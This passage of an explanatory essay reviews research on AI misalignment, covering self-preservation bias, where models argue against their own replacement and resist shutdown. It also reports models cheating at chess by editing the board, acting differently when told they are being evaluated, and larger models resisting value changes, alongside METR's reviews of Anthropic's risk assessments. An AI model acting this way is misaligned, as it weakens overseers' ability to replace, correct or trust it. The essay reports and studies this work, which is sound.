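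Suppose a company is using one AI system and considering another that scores two percentage points higher on average. The researchers tell a model that it is the current system and ask whether the company should switch. Then they tell it that it is the proposed replacement and ask again, with the same figures. A model may reasonably say no both times, because switching costs money, or yes both times. If it says no as the current system and yes as the replacement, its answer depends on which role it was given. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

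Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios. The rate of bias was over 40% for 13 of them and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. When playing the old system, models often cited switching costs and integration risks that they dismissed when playing the newcomer. The bias was worst when the newcomer was less than two points better, which left room for argument. It mostly persisted in a variant where the old system was known to produce insecure code.

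But a paperclip maximizer wouldn't necessarily resist replacement. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it could then no longer play chess. If its goal were for someone to play excellent chess, whether or not it was the robot, it should welcome a better player as its replacement. In the scenarios, the new system does the same job better, so a model whose only goal was to get the job done well would usually let itself be replaced. A model that refuses either has another goal that it expects the new system not to share, or is arguing for the side it was given, as a lawyer would.

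The effect of small prompt changes makes the second explanation more likely. Migliarini and colleagues added single sentences to the prompts for two versions of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model. One version follows instructions directly, and developers trained the other with reinforcement learning to reason at length first.

| Added to the prompt | Direct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
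| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

An agent determined to survive shouldn't change its choices so easily, though the direct version still favored itself in almost a third of scenarios after being told to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues think those remaining cases are a sign of something deeper than a failure to follow instructions. A similar dispute arose in 2025, after Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that AI agents had resisted being shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the agents might only have been dealing with conflicting instructions.

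A low rate isn't always a good sign either. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores. It may be consistent because it weighs the evidence or because it accepts any replacement.

### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Yufei He and colleagues asked in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Of the two versions of Qwen3-30B, the one with more reinforcement learning had less than half the other's self-preservation rate, which is evidence against the idea. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

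That seems to conflict with the evidence that reasoning models cheat more at chess and that o3 paid more attention to its grader as training went on. But careful thought leads to different behavior in different tests. A model that thinks for longer is more likely to notice that the figures favor the new model in an upgrade scenario, or that it can edit the board in a hopeless chess game. Reinforcement learning for reasoning makes a model better at finding the answer that scores well, which in the upgrade scenarios happens to be the unselfish one.

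The model may also infer what the test is for. Telling the reasoning version that it was being evaluated cut its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the direct version's rate hardly changed. Some of the apparent improvement from reasoning could therefore come from better guesses about what the examiner wants, which is closer to reward-seeking than to indifference about survival.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

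Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the paperclip picture against a rival, in which advanced AI fails by being a mess. A paperclip maximizer makes the same mistake every time. A messy AI makes a different mistake each time, and its failures resemble industrial accidents more than a plot. They measured the difference with a standard formula from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

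Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose an office needs 100 boxes of paperclips, and three AI agents each place the order four times.

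| Agent | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108, 112, 108, 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 99, 103, 99, 103 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Agents A and B make errors of almost the same size, but only A looks as if it wants extra paperclips. Agent C is far better than A, yet a much larger share of its error is incoherent. A high score on this measure means that a model's remaining mistakes follow no consistent direction, not that the model is unreliable.

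Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time.

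Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as coherent as smaller models or less so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

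This is evidence against the idea that greater intelligence automatically makes a model pursue one goal steadily. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model has the wrong goal, because the tasks had correct answers and, as far as the researchers could tell, training had rewarded the right thing. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers would worry that the resulting bias comes to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. For example, if Agent A orders too many boxes because its training score rewarded large orders, a more capable version would do so more reliably.

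The measure also depends on which result one records. Hacker-Opus used different methods in different simulations, but each time it was trying to satisfy a grader. Someone who recorded only its actions could call it incoherent.

Developers can also reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues found, as theory predicts, that averaging ten answers to the same question cut the variance to about a tenth and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is harder for an agent acting in the world, which can't send ten conflicting emails and then average them, though it could draft ten plans before choosing one.

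Averaging also helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues found no general gain in consistency with size. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter and combined many answers, which removes much of the variation. Hägele and colleagues measured the variation itself, often after long reasoning. A model can rank outcomes sensibly on average and still act inconsistently during a long task.

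The runaway games fit this account better than they first seem to. Within one run, a model kept increasing a single number for dozens of steps. But across runs, the failures started at different times and sometimes involved different objectives, whereas a paperclip maximizer would pursue paperclips every time.

None of these studies found a model that meets all three conditions. Large models have fairly consistent preferences over many things, small models sometimes fail to stop, and models of all sizes sometimes put a goal before people's interests. No one has shown all three in one model that pursues the same unlimited goal from one task to the next.

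### From present models to stronger ones

A model might leave the world's steel alone either because it has no goal that requires taking it or because it lacks the ability to take it. The difference is important for predicting what stronger models will do. One careful outside assessment of current models relied mostly on their lack of ability.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment in the company's July models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't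 confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it required no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers don't claim that the models have hidden goals. But if the main reason for confidence is that the models are weak, that confidence has to be re-established for each stronger model. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

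It is also becoming harder to show that models are weak. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate several weeks of frontier research, partly because the model made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

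The more hopeful view is that models trained on human data are moderate by habit and will stay so as they improve. Mazeika and colleagues provide some support for this. Larger models in their study were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, whereas one would expect less opposition if ability alone produced ruthlessness. However, larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later, which could be useful or a serious problem depending on whether those values are good. Both findings rest on models' stated preferences, and Mythos 5 showed how far a model's actions can differ from its answers.

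*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) gives rough probabilities for this view. Rohan Subramani is about 90% confident that today's models, on the vast majority of inputs, try to strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend. If that is right, he thinks there is about an 80% chance it will remain true up to early superintelligence. Together, these estimates imply about a 72% chance that it is true now and remains so until then, whereas MIRI expects that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals.

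Subramani nevertheless thinks misalignment would carry a more than 10% risk of existential catastrophe even if both claims were true, because of what models might do on the remaining inputs. An AI that performs a billion tasks a day and goes wrong on one in a million goes wrong a thousand times a day. Nearly all of those failures would probably be minor, but one serious failure by a superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same discussion that most of the danger still comes from AI that consistently has large unintended goals, though he thought rare lapses could make such an AI more likely.

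Evan Hubinger led the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers and now works at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned, and says he would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person. But he remains very worried about future models.

The best evidence for lasting moderation would come from models that could easily take more and don't. The game with a single level was a tiny example, because only the model's own choice kept the number small. A more demanding test would leave a capable agent with spare computing power and weeks of unsupervised time after it finished its task, without any hint that someone was testing it. Hiding the test becomes the hardest requirement to meet as models get better at recognizing tests.
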